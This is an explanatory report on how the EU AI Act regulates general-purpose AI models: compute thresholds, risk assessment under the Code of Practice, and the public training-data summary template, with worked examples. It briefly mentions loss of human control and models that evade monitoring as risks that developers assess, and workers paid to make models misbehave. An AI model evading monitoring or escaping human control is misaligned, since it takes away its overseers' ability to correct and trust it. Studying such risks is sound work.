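# Regulating general-purpose AI by risk, and documenting training data before release

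## General-purpose models, their training data and the idea of regulating by risk

A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many tasks, such as translating, writing software and summarising documents, and that businesses can build into many products. Examples include the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train a model by using software to adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts a very large body of text or images well. What the model can do depends partly on what that data contains. Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. California requires a similar data summary, and several US states require large developers to publish safety frameworks.

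### Models, products and the companies behind them

Article 3 of the AI Act, as the European Commission publishes it, defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality", competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other systems. The definition excludes models that a developer still uses only for research or prototyping.

Breadth is hard to measure, so the Commission added a numerical guide in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). According to its *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP (one FLOP is one arithmetic operation) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset takes about that much computation, far less than training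 the leading models. Because the threshold is only a guide, the rules can exclude a narrow model above it and cover a versatile one below it.

The Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems. Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, describes models as essential components that need further parts, such as a user interface, to become AI systems. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built on a GPT model. The European Commission applies the same distinction to AI agents. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as a system because it usually has some form of interface.

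Providers and downstream developers have different duties. The provider is the company or body that develops a model and places it on the market under its own name, whether or not it charges. A downstream developer builds a product on someone else's model. If a recruitment firm pays for access to Claude and builds a tool that sorts CVs, the firm is the downstream developer and Anthropic, which makes Claude, is the provider. The EU duties begin when the provider places the model on the market, which means first making it available in the EU, whether as a download, through a connection that other companies' software can call, or inside the provider's own app.

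Downstream developers often train a model further on their own data. The Commission treats them as providers only if the extra training uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, a threshold very few will reach. Those that become providers need to document only their changes and the new data.

### How developers train a model, and on what

Training has two main parts. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in trillions of tokens of general text. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves, including whether it follows instructions, which requests it refuses and how it reasons through a problem.

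Most companies keep the details private, so the clearest worked example comes from a non-profit, the Allen Institute for AI, which released all the data for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pre-training on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly web pages and other sources common in open models, plus a new collection of academic PDFs. A "midtraining" stage then used 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and a further stage of 50 or 100 billion tokens taught the models to handle long documents. Post-training began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked examples. Preference tuning came next, using pairs of better and worse answers. The last step was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training software strengthens whatever led to high-scoring attempts.

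The stages differ greatly in size. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 45 billion tokens for Olmo 3's post-training, less than 1% of the total. For another open model family, it lists 8 trillion tokens of pre-training, 3.2 trillion in the middle stages and 37.5 billion in post-training, an even smaller share. A description of training data that weights sources by volume will therefore barely cover the data that do most to shape a model's conduct. The stages also overlap in content. The Olmo team deliberately put instructions and examples of step-by-step reasoning into midtraining, so the labels "pre-training" and "post-training" do not cleanly separate raw web text from material that teaches a model how to respond.

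Commercial developers draw on more kinds of data than the web alone. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which the company filed for its model Claude Opus 5 under the EU rules, touches on all the main ones:

- Public datasets, which anyone can download. Anthropic names Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and mentions specialised datasets on the platforms GitHub and Hugging Face.
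- Licensed and other private data. Anthropic has commercial licences with rightsholders, and it also obtains private datasets from other parties, which it describes only as covering "diverse domains and content types".
- The provider's own crawls. A crawler is a program that visits web pages and copies them. Anthropic's, called ClaudeBot, gathered data for this model from March 2024 to July 2026.
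- User data. Anthropic may train on the chats and coding sessions of people who allow it or who send feedback, and on data from its employees' use of internal models.
- Synthetic data, meaning text or images that other AI models generated. Some of it came from Anthropic models that are not on the market.
- Human feedback, such as people's choices between two answers. In its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes engaging workers through data platforms to select preferences, evaluate safety and try to make the models misbehave.

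Anthropic adds that part of the data came from physical texts it had acquired. The whole corpus for Opus 5 held more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images. An author wants to know about the crawls and the physical texts, and a user wants to know about the chats. Someone worried about dangerous knowledge may care most about a few specialised scientific datasets.

### Duties that grow with expected harm

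Risk-based regulation sets duties in proportion to the harm lawmakers expect from an activity. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. It gives no formula, but the simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing €1 million is an expected loss of €1,000. In practice, regulators seldom calculate risk this way. They sort activities into classes and attach heavier duties to the riskier ones.

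The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four risk classes for AI systems. The law bans nine practices, including social scoring and AI manipulation that harms people. It permits high-risk uses under strict conditions, such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams, decides on credit or assists in robotic surgery. Limited-risk systems carry light duties, and systems with minimal or no risk carry none. A system's class depends on its use. Someone who knows that a program sorts CVs can ask who is harmed when it errs, how often it errs and how serious the harm is.

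A general-purpose model fits this scheme badly because it has no single use. The same model can sort CVs in one product and suggest recipes in another. The Act's terms for AI systems, however, depend on an "intended purpose", which is the use that the provider intends and describes in its instructions and sales material. "Performance" means the ability to achieve that purpose, and "reasonably foreseeable misuse" means predictable use outside it. Calculating a general-purpose model's expected harm would require multiplying probability by severity for every use, weighting each result by how often people use the model that way, and adding the results. The provider does not have a complete list of uses on release day, and may never have one if anyone can download the model. The downstream developer knows the use but not what went into the model.

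The EU responded by adding a separate set of duties for models. Every provider must document its model, and providers of the most capable models must also address systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm that such models could cause. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. This second scale is based on capability, with training compute as a proxy. The proxy is workable because a developer can count FLOP before it has any customers. But capability is not the same as harm, since a very capable model with good safeguards could plausibly do less damage than a weaker one with none.

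### Three documents

The model rules produce three documents that matter for everything that follows.

| Document | Who must produce it | Who it is for | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training-data summary | Every provider, open-source ones included | The public | The content used to train the model, in general terms |
| Technical documentation | Every provider, with an exemption for many open-source models | The AI Office, on request | Design, training process, data, compute and energy use |
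| Risk assessment | Providers of models with systemic risk | The provider's own decision-makers and the AI Office | Possible large-scale harms, where they come from and what the provider has done about them |

The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises these providers. The open-source exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. Providers must also give downstream developers information on the model's intended tasks, limits and training data, so that those developers can meet their own obligations.

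Only the training-data summary has to be public, and its scope is narrow. A reader can learn from Anthropic's summary that the company trained Opus 5 on some users' chats, but not whether the model could help someone make a weapon. That question belongs in the risk assessment, which is based mostly on tests of the finished model.

### From datasheets to GPT-4

Researchers proposed documentation of this sort years before any law required it. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, borrowed the idea from electronics, where every capacitor comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. They wrote questions for dataset creators in seven groups: motivation, composition, collection, processing, uses, distribution and maintenance. Some of the questions ask whether the people in the data consented and whether anyone could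 identify them. The team wanted creators to read the questions before collecting any data, and opposed automating the answers because a main aim was to make creators think about what they were doing. They did not intend a datasheet as proof of what a dataset contains.

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), the companion proposal for models, asked developers to release each model with a one- or two-page record of its intended uses and how well it works for different groups of people, for instance by sex and skin type. Its two examples were single-purpose models, one that detects smiles and one that detects toxic comments. Its outline notes that the section on training data "may not be possible to provide in practice" and asks only for a minimum, such as the distribution of various factors in the data.

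Both ideas spread. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) reports more than 2,000 citations for each and notes that model cards are used on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. But the leading commercial developers came to disclose less about their training data.

In 2020 OpenAI's researchers published the data mix of GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020):

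| Dataset | Share of training examples | Passes through the data | Size in tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common Crawl, filtered | 60% | 0.44 | 410 billion |
| WebText2 (pages gathered by following links) | 22% | 2.9 | 19 billion |
| Books1 | 8% | 1.9 | 12 billion |
| Books2 | 8% | 0.43 | 55 billion |
| Wikipedia | 3% | 3.4 | 3 billion |

An outsider can learn a good deal from the table's five rows. OpenAI favoured sources it thought were better, training on Wikipedia more than three times over but on less than half of its web crawl. The researchers also described cutting 45 terabytes of crawled text to 570 gigabytes, and admitted that a bug had left some test questions in the training data. But the table identifies *Books1* and *Books2* only by name, and *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that OpenAI had not released either collection.

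Three years later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described the sources of its pre-training data in half a sentence, as publicly available data and data licensed from third parties. OpenAI withheld how it had built the dataset, along with the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety. The report did disclose a few details, such as that parts of one benchmark had been included in the training set by mistake.

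GPT-4 is now out of date, but developers still disclose little about their training data. Stanford researchers and their colleagues score developers each year on 100 indicators of openness. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports average scores of 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025, with training data among the most opaque topics. Some of the variation comes from changes in method. Companies could submit unpublished information for the first time in 2024, and in 2025 the team changed the indicators and added new companies. But adding companies doesn't explain why Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, and the team found that some companies had stopped disclosing information they previously shared.

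Releasing a model's parameters for download does not always mean documenting its training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the standard definition of open source. Olmo 3 shows that full release is possible, at least for a non-profit whose models are well short of the frontier. Anthropic's system card for its frontier models Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes their training data in one paragraph, as a "proprietary mix" of public information, public and private datasets and synthetic data.

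### Three positions on what to do

Some people would regulate general-purpose models like other products that can hurt people. They would require the provider to document, before release, what it trained the model on and what harm the model could do, because a released model spreads into products that the provider does not control. EU law broadly follows this approach, with a short public summary and fuller confidential records.

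Others want providers to publicly disclose much more about their training data. In *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024), the think tank Open Future, working with the Mozilla Foundation, argued that providers should identify their datasets, list the sources, and explain how they obtained and filtered the data. It cited privacy, discrimination, scientific research and fair competition as well as copyright, and rejected trade secrecy as a blanket excuse.

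The remaining position is that the model is the wrong thing to regulate. On this argument, a model on a server harms nobody, and the danger depends on who uses it, for what, and how carefully the company behind it behaves. Lawmakers should therefore write rules for particular uses, supervise the few largest developers as organisations, or make companies pay for the harm they cause. If that is right, an inventory of training data may still help authors enforce their copyright, but it will do little to improve safety.

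## Risk assessment duties for the most capable models in the EU

The EU regulates general-purpose models in two tiers. Article 53 of the AI Act applies to every provider and mostly requires documentation. Article 55 applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. They must also test their models, assess and reduce the large-scale harm the models could cause, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the computers that hold them against theft and attack.

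### The two tiers

Article 53 requires providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, in addition to the technical documentation, the information for downstream developers and the training-data summary. Under that policy, they must find and respect rights reservations, which are statements by copyright holders refusing text and data mining. Article 54 requires providers based outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

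A model enters the second tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A risk is systemic if it is specific to such capabilities, significantly affects the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products that contain the model. The effect on the market must arise because the model reaches so many people or because it could harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

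The threshold for counting among the most advanced models is relative to other models. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission expects this threshold to rise as capabilities increase. A model that was among the most advanced in 2024 may no longer count in 2027, even if it could still do as much damage.

### Working out the compute

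Article 51 uses training compute as a stand-in for high-impact capabilities. A model is presumed to have them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the 10^23 FLOP indicator for the first tier.

For many language models, a provider can estimate total training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens. The factor is 6 because processing each token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The first two rows below show anonymous models from the Commission's guidelines, and the other two show hypothetical models.

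| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 | Below the first-tier indicator |
| 600 million | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 | First tier |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | First tier |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Presumed second tier |

The smallest model in the table passes the 10^23 threshold, unlike a model six times its size, because the smaller model was trained on eleven times as much text. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens enters the second tier at about 111 billion parameters.

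The formula works for "dense" models, which use every parameter to process every token. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, and their providers should count only the active ones. A model with 600 billion parameters that uses 40 billion per token would need only about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP for the same 15 trillion tokens, well under the threshold. Providers can instead multiply the number of chips by the running time, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed in use. Whichever method they choose, the Commission wants an estimate accurate to within 30%.

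The Commission's general rule is that a provider must count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including post-training. If a provider generates 100 private synthetic examples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. It can leave out compute used for publicly available synthetic data, safety tests and failed experiments. It can also leave out compute used to train the "parent" model in distillation, a technique in which one model learns to imitate another, usually larger, model.

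### Notification, rebuttal and designation

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model's training compute crossing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. Since providers reserve computers well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before the main pre-training run starts. The AI Office can therefore learn of a frontier model before the provider trains it. The Commission treats risk assessment as continuous from the start of that run, with fuller assessments at regular intervals and before key decisions.

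A provider can challenge the presumption by arguing that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, and can submit benchmark results, forecasts or details of the architecture and data curation. The burden of proof is on the provider, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission has ruled out in advance the argument that safeguards have already dealt with the danger. Safeguards count as a way of meeting Article 55, so a powerful but well-protected model stays in the second tier and its provider has to keep the safeguards working.

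The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the second tier, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset, benchmark results and the number of business users. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment, but only if it has new reasons. A company that retrains someone else's second-tier model heavily enough to become its provider also takes on second-tier duties.

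Open-source providers are exempt from some first-tier duties. They do not have to prepare technical documentation, give information to downstream developers or appoint an EU representative if the licence lets anyone obtain, use, change and share the model, and they publish its parameters, architecture and information on usage. The Commission rejects licences that permit only research or require a separate agreement once a product passes a certain number of users. It also denies the exemption to providers that offer the model only on their own site and show advertisements there. It allows licences to restrict dangerous applications if the limits are proportionate.

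These providers must still have a copyright policy and provide a training-data summary, because published parameters reveal little about the data used to train a model. Providers of second-tier models get none of these exemptions.

### The Code of Practice, step by step

Article 55 does not specify what a good risk assessment looks like. The detail is in the Code of Practice, a voluntary code that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025), the Commission and the member states confirmed the code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Its chapters on transparency and copyright concern all providers, while the third, on safety and security, is for the second tier.

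A company that signs this chapter first writes a framework explaining how and when it will assess its models, and reviews it at least once a year. For each model it then works through six steps:

1. It identifies the risks. Four are compulsory: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The company must also look for others, such as threats to fundamental rights, and describe how each could lead to harm.
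2. It analyses each risk. The company gathers general evidence, such as past incidents and research, and tests the model, for instance by having specialists try to extract dangerous help from it. It then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Independent evaluators must normally take part, with exceptions for models that are no riskier than one already assessed and for companies that cannot find anyone qualified.
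3. It decides what risk is acceptable. The company defines levels for each risk, usually in terms of what the model can do, and adds a safety margin. If the risk is too high, it must hold back or restrict the model until it has fixed the problem.
4. It reduces the risk. Options include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse, monitoring how people use it and releasing it in stages. The company must also protect the parameters from thieves, including its own staff.
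5. It reports to the AI Office. The full report is due by the time the company places the model on the market, although a company acting in good faith can send an interim version and finish up to 15 business days later.
6. It reports serious incidents. The deadline for a first report is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

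The third step gives companies the most freedom. The Code sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk, so two companies could get the same test result and make different decisions. The AI Office receives the company's reasoning and can intervene if it disagrees, but it does not license models before release. This is a much weaker check than the approval a new medicine needs.

Training data have a minor role in this process, which relies mainly on tests of the model itself. The Code mentions reviewing the data, for example to look for tampering, as one possible source of evidence in the second step, and filtering the data as one possible safeguard in the fourth.

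Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code in 2025, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign (PPC Land, *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, 2025) and complained that the Code went beyond the Act. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, "most of the relevant providers" of the most advanced models have signed.

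A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with Article 55. The Commission expects non-signatories to show how they comply, for instance by comparing their own measures with the Code's, and warns that they may face more requests for information and access. The Code is therefore the practical benchmark even for Meta, which did not sign it. It is meant to serve only until the EU has formal technical standards.

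### Dates, and what the AI Omnibus changed

The EU eased or delayed parts of its AI Act through a law called the AI Omnibus. The law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules on high-risk uses would have started to apply, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

| Date | What starts |
| --- | --- |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of newly released general-purpose models, in both tiers |
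| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties, including with fines |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual content or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses, such as sorting CVs (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products (originally August 2027) |

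The Omnibus did not change the dates for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that enforcement against their providers began on schedule. As a result, from August 2026 to December 2027, the Commission can act against the provider of a powerful model for assessing its risks badly, while the Act's main safety rules for software that screens job applicants do not yet apply. People who think lawmakers should regulate uses rather than models will see this as the wrong order.

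The grace period for older models matters less than it seems, because few models released before August 2025 will be near the frontier by August 2027. Some may still be running inside other companies' products.

### Compute as a measure of risk

The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" for a model's generality and capabilities. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* argues that the proxy has got worse. When lawmakers drafted the Act, pre-training accounted for 90–99% of training compute, and more pre-training reliably produced a stronger model. Developers now also rely on distillation, synthetic data and post-training that teaches models to reason.

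Distillation shows the problem most clearly. Suppose a company trains the 400-billion-parameter model in the table above, at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and then trains a 10-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens to imitate it. The smaller model may inherit much of the parent's capability, but its own training takes about 9 × 10^23 FLOP. Since the parent's training does not count, the smaller model stays far below the threshold unless the company uses a great deal of compute to generate private data for it.

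Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives similar evidence in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in capabilities, and that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. Kaplan also led the 2020 research that the Commission cites for its 6 × parameters × tokens formula. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic clarified that this includes post-training.

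Those models are still in the second tier. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP is below Anthropic's figure but at five times the EU's. Overestimates also matter less to the Commission, which gets its numbers from providers, than to outsiders trying to work out which models the law covers.

Kaplan's comparison of individual models is a bigger problem for the threshold. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better than o3 on the pre-training measure but scored lower on the index, at 137 against 149. The test conditions varied, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but post-training evidently can add a lot of capability, and a threshold based on the size of the whole training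 run may barely reflect that gain.

How fast does a fixed threshold go out of date? Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single capability scale, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that

capability = k × log(compute) + b

where k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the training recipe, including its data. From three families of Meta's Llama models they estimated k at 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing the second number by the first gives about 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, so the compute needed to reach a given capability falls roughly sixfold each year.

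The estimate is uncertain, mainly because k is uncertain. Estimates from individual Llama families range from no improvement to a fiftyfold gain. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match an earlier model falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. A commenter objected that a few unusually inefficient models, such as Grok 3, drive the result. But catch-up progress is the relevant measure for a fixed compute threshold, because the worry is that a later developer could reach a dangerous capability with too little compute to trigger the law.

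The table applies several of these rates to a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Compute needed after two years (FLOP) |
| --- | --- |
| None (lowest figure from Ho and colleagues) | 10^25 |
| 6 times (their central estimate) | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 16 times (MIRI's low figure) | 3.9 × 10^22 |
| 60 times (MIRI's high figure) | 2.8 × 10^21 |

At the central rate, the compute needed to match a given model falls by a factor of 36 in two years. A developer could then match a model at the second-tier threshold with less than a twentieth of the compute used for the 70-billion-parameter model above, and would have only first-tier duties. At MIRI's rates, the compute for the matching model would fall below even the 10^23 indicator.

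Much of the gain in training efficiency may come from better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times more efficient, and newer designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. They used at most 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the EU threshold, so the ratio could be different at the frontier. If it holds there, two models trained with the same compute can differ greatly in capability because of their training data, which the FLOP count does not reflect.

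The case for keeping a compute threshold is mostly practical. A provider knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, but it can't get benchmark scores until it has a model to test. A small company can show with one multiplication that it is far below the second tier. Despite his doubts, Kaplan considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. He would prefer developers to pace their work by models' final capabilities, whether models can evade monitoring, and how much AI contributes to building new AI, with independent evaluators checking from inside the companies. Those are better measures of danger, but someone has to decide which companies to inspect, and compute is a reasonable way to choose them.

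EU law presumes that a general-purpose AI model has high-impact capabilities if the compute used to train it exceeds a set threshold, and the tests in Article 55 of the AI Act then apply. The Commission can change the threshold or add benchmarks through delegated acts, which don't require a new law.

Choosing a new threshold would be difficult, though. The Commission would have to cut it about sixfold a year to keep covering the same capabilities, and would soon impose frontier duties on small and mediocre models. If it wanted to cover only the most advanced models, as the Act's relative definition suggests, it may have to raise the threshold as the leading companies spend more. Raising it makes sense if models are dangerous mainly when they are ahead of everyone else's defences. It makes much less sense for biological weapons, because help that was dangerous in 2024 is probably still dangerous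 when it comes from a cheaper model. The Commission can designate such models individually, but only if the AI Office notices them without anyone being required to report them.

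## What developers must document about training data

The training-data summary is the main source of information about what a model was trained on. Reports of training compute do not include it. Article 53 requires the summary to be "sufficiently detailed". Recital 107 adds that it should be comprehensive in scope rather than technically detailed, and should help copyright holders and others enforce their rights.

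The AI Office turned these phrases into a template that providers must use. The European Commission published it in the *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), nine days before the duty began. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the template as a six-page form with three parts, covering general information, data sources and data processing.

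To see how much a completed form reveals, suppose a large Canadian company, Larkfield, is about to release a chatbot model, Larkfield-1, in the EU. It trained the model on 12 trillion tokens of text and 400 million images.

### The model and the size of its data

Larkfield first lists its name and contact details, those of its EU representative, the exact version of the model and the release date. If it had built Larkfield-1 by modifying another company's model, it would name that model under "dependencies" and link to its summary.

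It then ticks a size band for each modality, meaning each kind of data.

| Modality | Lowest band | Middle band | Highest band |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text | Under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion | Over 10 trillion |
| Images | Under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | Over 1 billion |
| Audio | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |
| Video | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |

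The bands are very wide. Larkfield ticks the highest one for its 12 trillion tokens of text, and so does a competitor with 50 trillion. The middle text band covers a ten-thousandfold range, so it would include both GPT-3, whose datasets held about 500 billion tokens, and a model with almost twenty times as much data.

Larkfield also describes the types of content in each modality, such as fiction, press articles or source code. It gives the date it last acquired data and describes the languages covered, particularly the EU's official ones. All of this applies to post-training as well as pre-training, but not to documents the model looks up while answering a question, unless it is also trained on them.

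### Where the data came from

The template requires a provider to name and link to each "large" public dataset, meaning one that anyone can download for free and that makes up more than 3% of the provider's public data in that modality. Providers measure the size after filtering.

Larkfield used public text datasets totalling 10 trillion tokens, so it must name each one larger than 300 billion tokens, or 3% of the total. Three datasets exceed that cut-off: a web archive of 8.5 trillion tokens, a code collection of 900 billion and a set of academic papers of 350 billion. The other forty datasets total 250 billion tokens, and Larkfield can describe them in general terms. Because each named dataset must exceed 3% of the total, no provider has to name more than 33 for one modality.

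This rule measures a dataset's size, which can be very different from its effect on the model. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Wikipedia more than three times over, but Wikipedia was less than 1% of the size of the filtered Common Crawl data, so the EU rule would not have required OpenAI to name it. Olmo 3's post-training datasets would also be too small to reach the cut-off. One of Larkfield's forty small datasets could be a collection of virology papers, and a reader worried about biological weapons might see only the words "scientific text".

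The second category is private data. Larkfield has licensed articles from a news publisher and pictures from a photo agency. It only has to tick "yes" and say that the licences cover text and images. The Commission reasons that rightsholders already know about agreements they signed. This makes sense for the publisher, but a freelance photographer whose agency sold access to its archive may never have seen the contract.

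A provider names other private datasets, such as those from data brokers, only if they are already publicly known. Larkfield bought call-centre transcripts in an unannounced sale, so it describes their content and language in general terms.

Data from the provider's own crawler requires more detail. Larkfield must give the crawler's name and purpose, the period of collection and the kinds of website it visited. It should also explain how the crawler handles paywalls, passwords and robots.txt, a file listing pages that a website's owner doesn't want crawled. It must also list the top 10% of domains, ranked by how much content it took from each. Larkfield crawled 2 million domains, so it lists 200,000.

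Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% of the domains they crawl or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. The limit of 1,000 applies to any such company that crawls more than 20,000 domains, so one that crawls 2 million would list 1,000 rather than 100,000.

A local newspaper whose website ranks 250,000th would not appear on Larkfield's list. The Commission recommends but does not require that providers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they scraped a particular domain. The list also gives only domain names, such as "example.com", so a blogger on a large hosting platform would find only the platform's name.

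A provider can avoid much of this detail by getting its web pages from someone else. Common Crawl counts as a public dataset, so a provider that uses it names Common Crawl and doesn't list domains. Anyone can search the archive for a particular page, but the provider only has to explain its general approach to selecting material. An author may therefore learn that the provider had access to a page, but not whether it kept the page after filtering.

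The remaining sources need less explanation:

- For user data, the provider answers two yes-or-no questions, one about conversations with the model and one about its other products. If it used data from other products, it describes them. It does not have to give the amount of data or the number of users.
- For synthetic data, it names any general-purpose models on the market that generated the material. It also gives information about other models it used, including unreleased ones, and in some cases a general description of their training data. Otherwise a company could train one model on books it did not want to disclose, and then train a second on the first model's output.
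- A final category takes in everything else, such as scanned books and examples that paid workers wrote.

### Opt-outs, illegal content and what the form omits

The last part of the template covers how the provider processed the data. Larkfield states whether it has signed the Code of Practice and describes how it found and respected rights reservations, including which opt-out signals it recognises. It also describes in general terms how it removed illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and unauthorised copies of protected works.

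Providers do not have to explain how they selected data to make the model more capable. There is also no required field for material that is legal but dangerous. If Larkfield had removed papers on making viruses more infectious, the kind of safeguard the Code of Practice suggests, the only place to mention it would be an optional box.

The template also leaves out the exact mix of data, the individual works and the names of licensed datasets. Someone reading Larkfield's summary would not learn that 71% of the training text came from one web archive, or how many times Larkfield trained on the academic papers. The Commission considers a list of works more than a "summary", and it left out the mix to protect trade secrets. Open Future and other campaigners had wanted the template to require more detail.

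### Two completed summaries

Providers have filled in the same form very differently. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers a leading commercial model. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers Apertus 1.5, an open model whose developers aim to release all its training data.

| Field | GPT-6 Astra | Apertus 1.5 |
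| --- | --- | --- |
| Amount of text | Over 10 trillion tokens | Over 10 trillion, with the actual figure of 17 trillion added |
| Named public datasets | Common Crawl | 18, with links, plus a link to a full list |
| Commercial licences | "Other", with an explanation | None |
| Crawled domains | Categories of website, no names | None listed, although the institute ticked "yes" for crawlers |
| User data | From products such as ChatGPT and Codex | None |
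| Models that generated synthetic data | GPT-5.4, 5.5 and 5.6, plus unnamed others | None named, although the institute ticked "yes" for synthetic data |

OpenAI's answer on domains mentions patent repositories, government resources, document-sharing services and "region-specific portals", among others, instead of giving the list the template requires. The company added a third box to the yes-or-no question about licences and explained that it forms broad partnerships, which may include access to archives. It answered "no" to the question about training on conversations with the model and "yes" to the one about other products, so someone who read only the first answer could wrongly conclude that OpenAI had not trained Astra on users' chats.

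The Apertus summary is much more useful for finding out what went into the model, but it isn't complete either. The institute did not name its crawler or the models used to generate its synthetic data. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, an index of published summaries, still grades the Apertus summary A+ for usefulness, compared with D+ for Astra.

### Publication, updates and older models

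A provider must publish its summary by the time it places the model on the market. OpenAI dated Astra's summary 2 September 2026, the day before the model's EU release. This timing helps customers choose a model, but it gives rightsholders no chance to object before training. The summary must be easy to find on the provider's website and must accompany the model wherever the provider distributes it publicly, such as on a model download site.

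A provider that trains a released model on more data must publish an updated summary if the new data change its content. According to the European Commission, updates are due every six months, or sooner if the new data require a "materially significant" change. If Larkfield released its model on 1 March and kept training it on new data, it would have to publish an update by 1 September.

Several versions of a model can share a summary if its content would be identical for each. Otherwise, the summary for a later version can cover only the added data and link to the original. The same approach applies to downstream developers that become providers, so a reader may have to follow several links to find all the training data used for a product.

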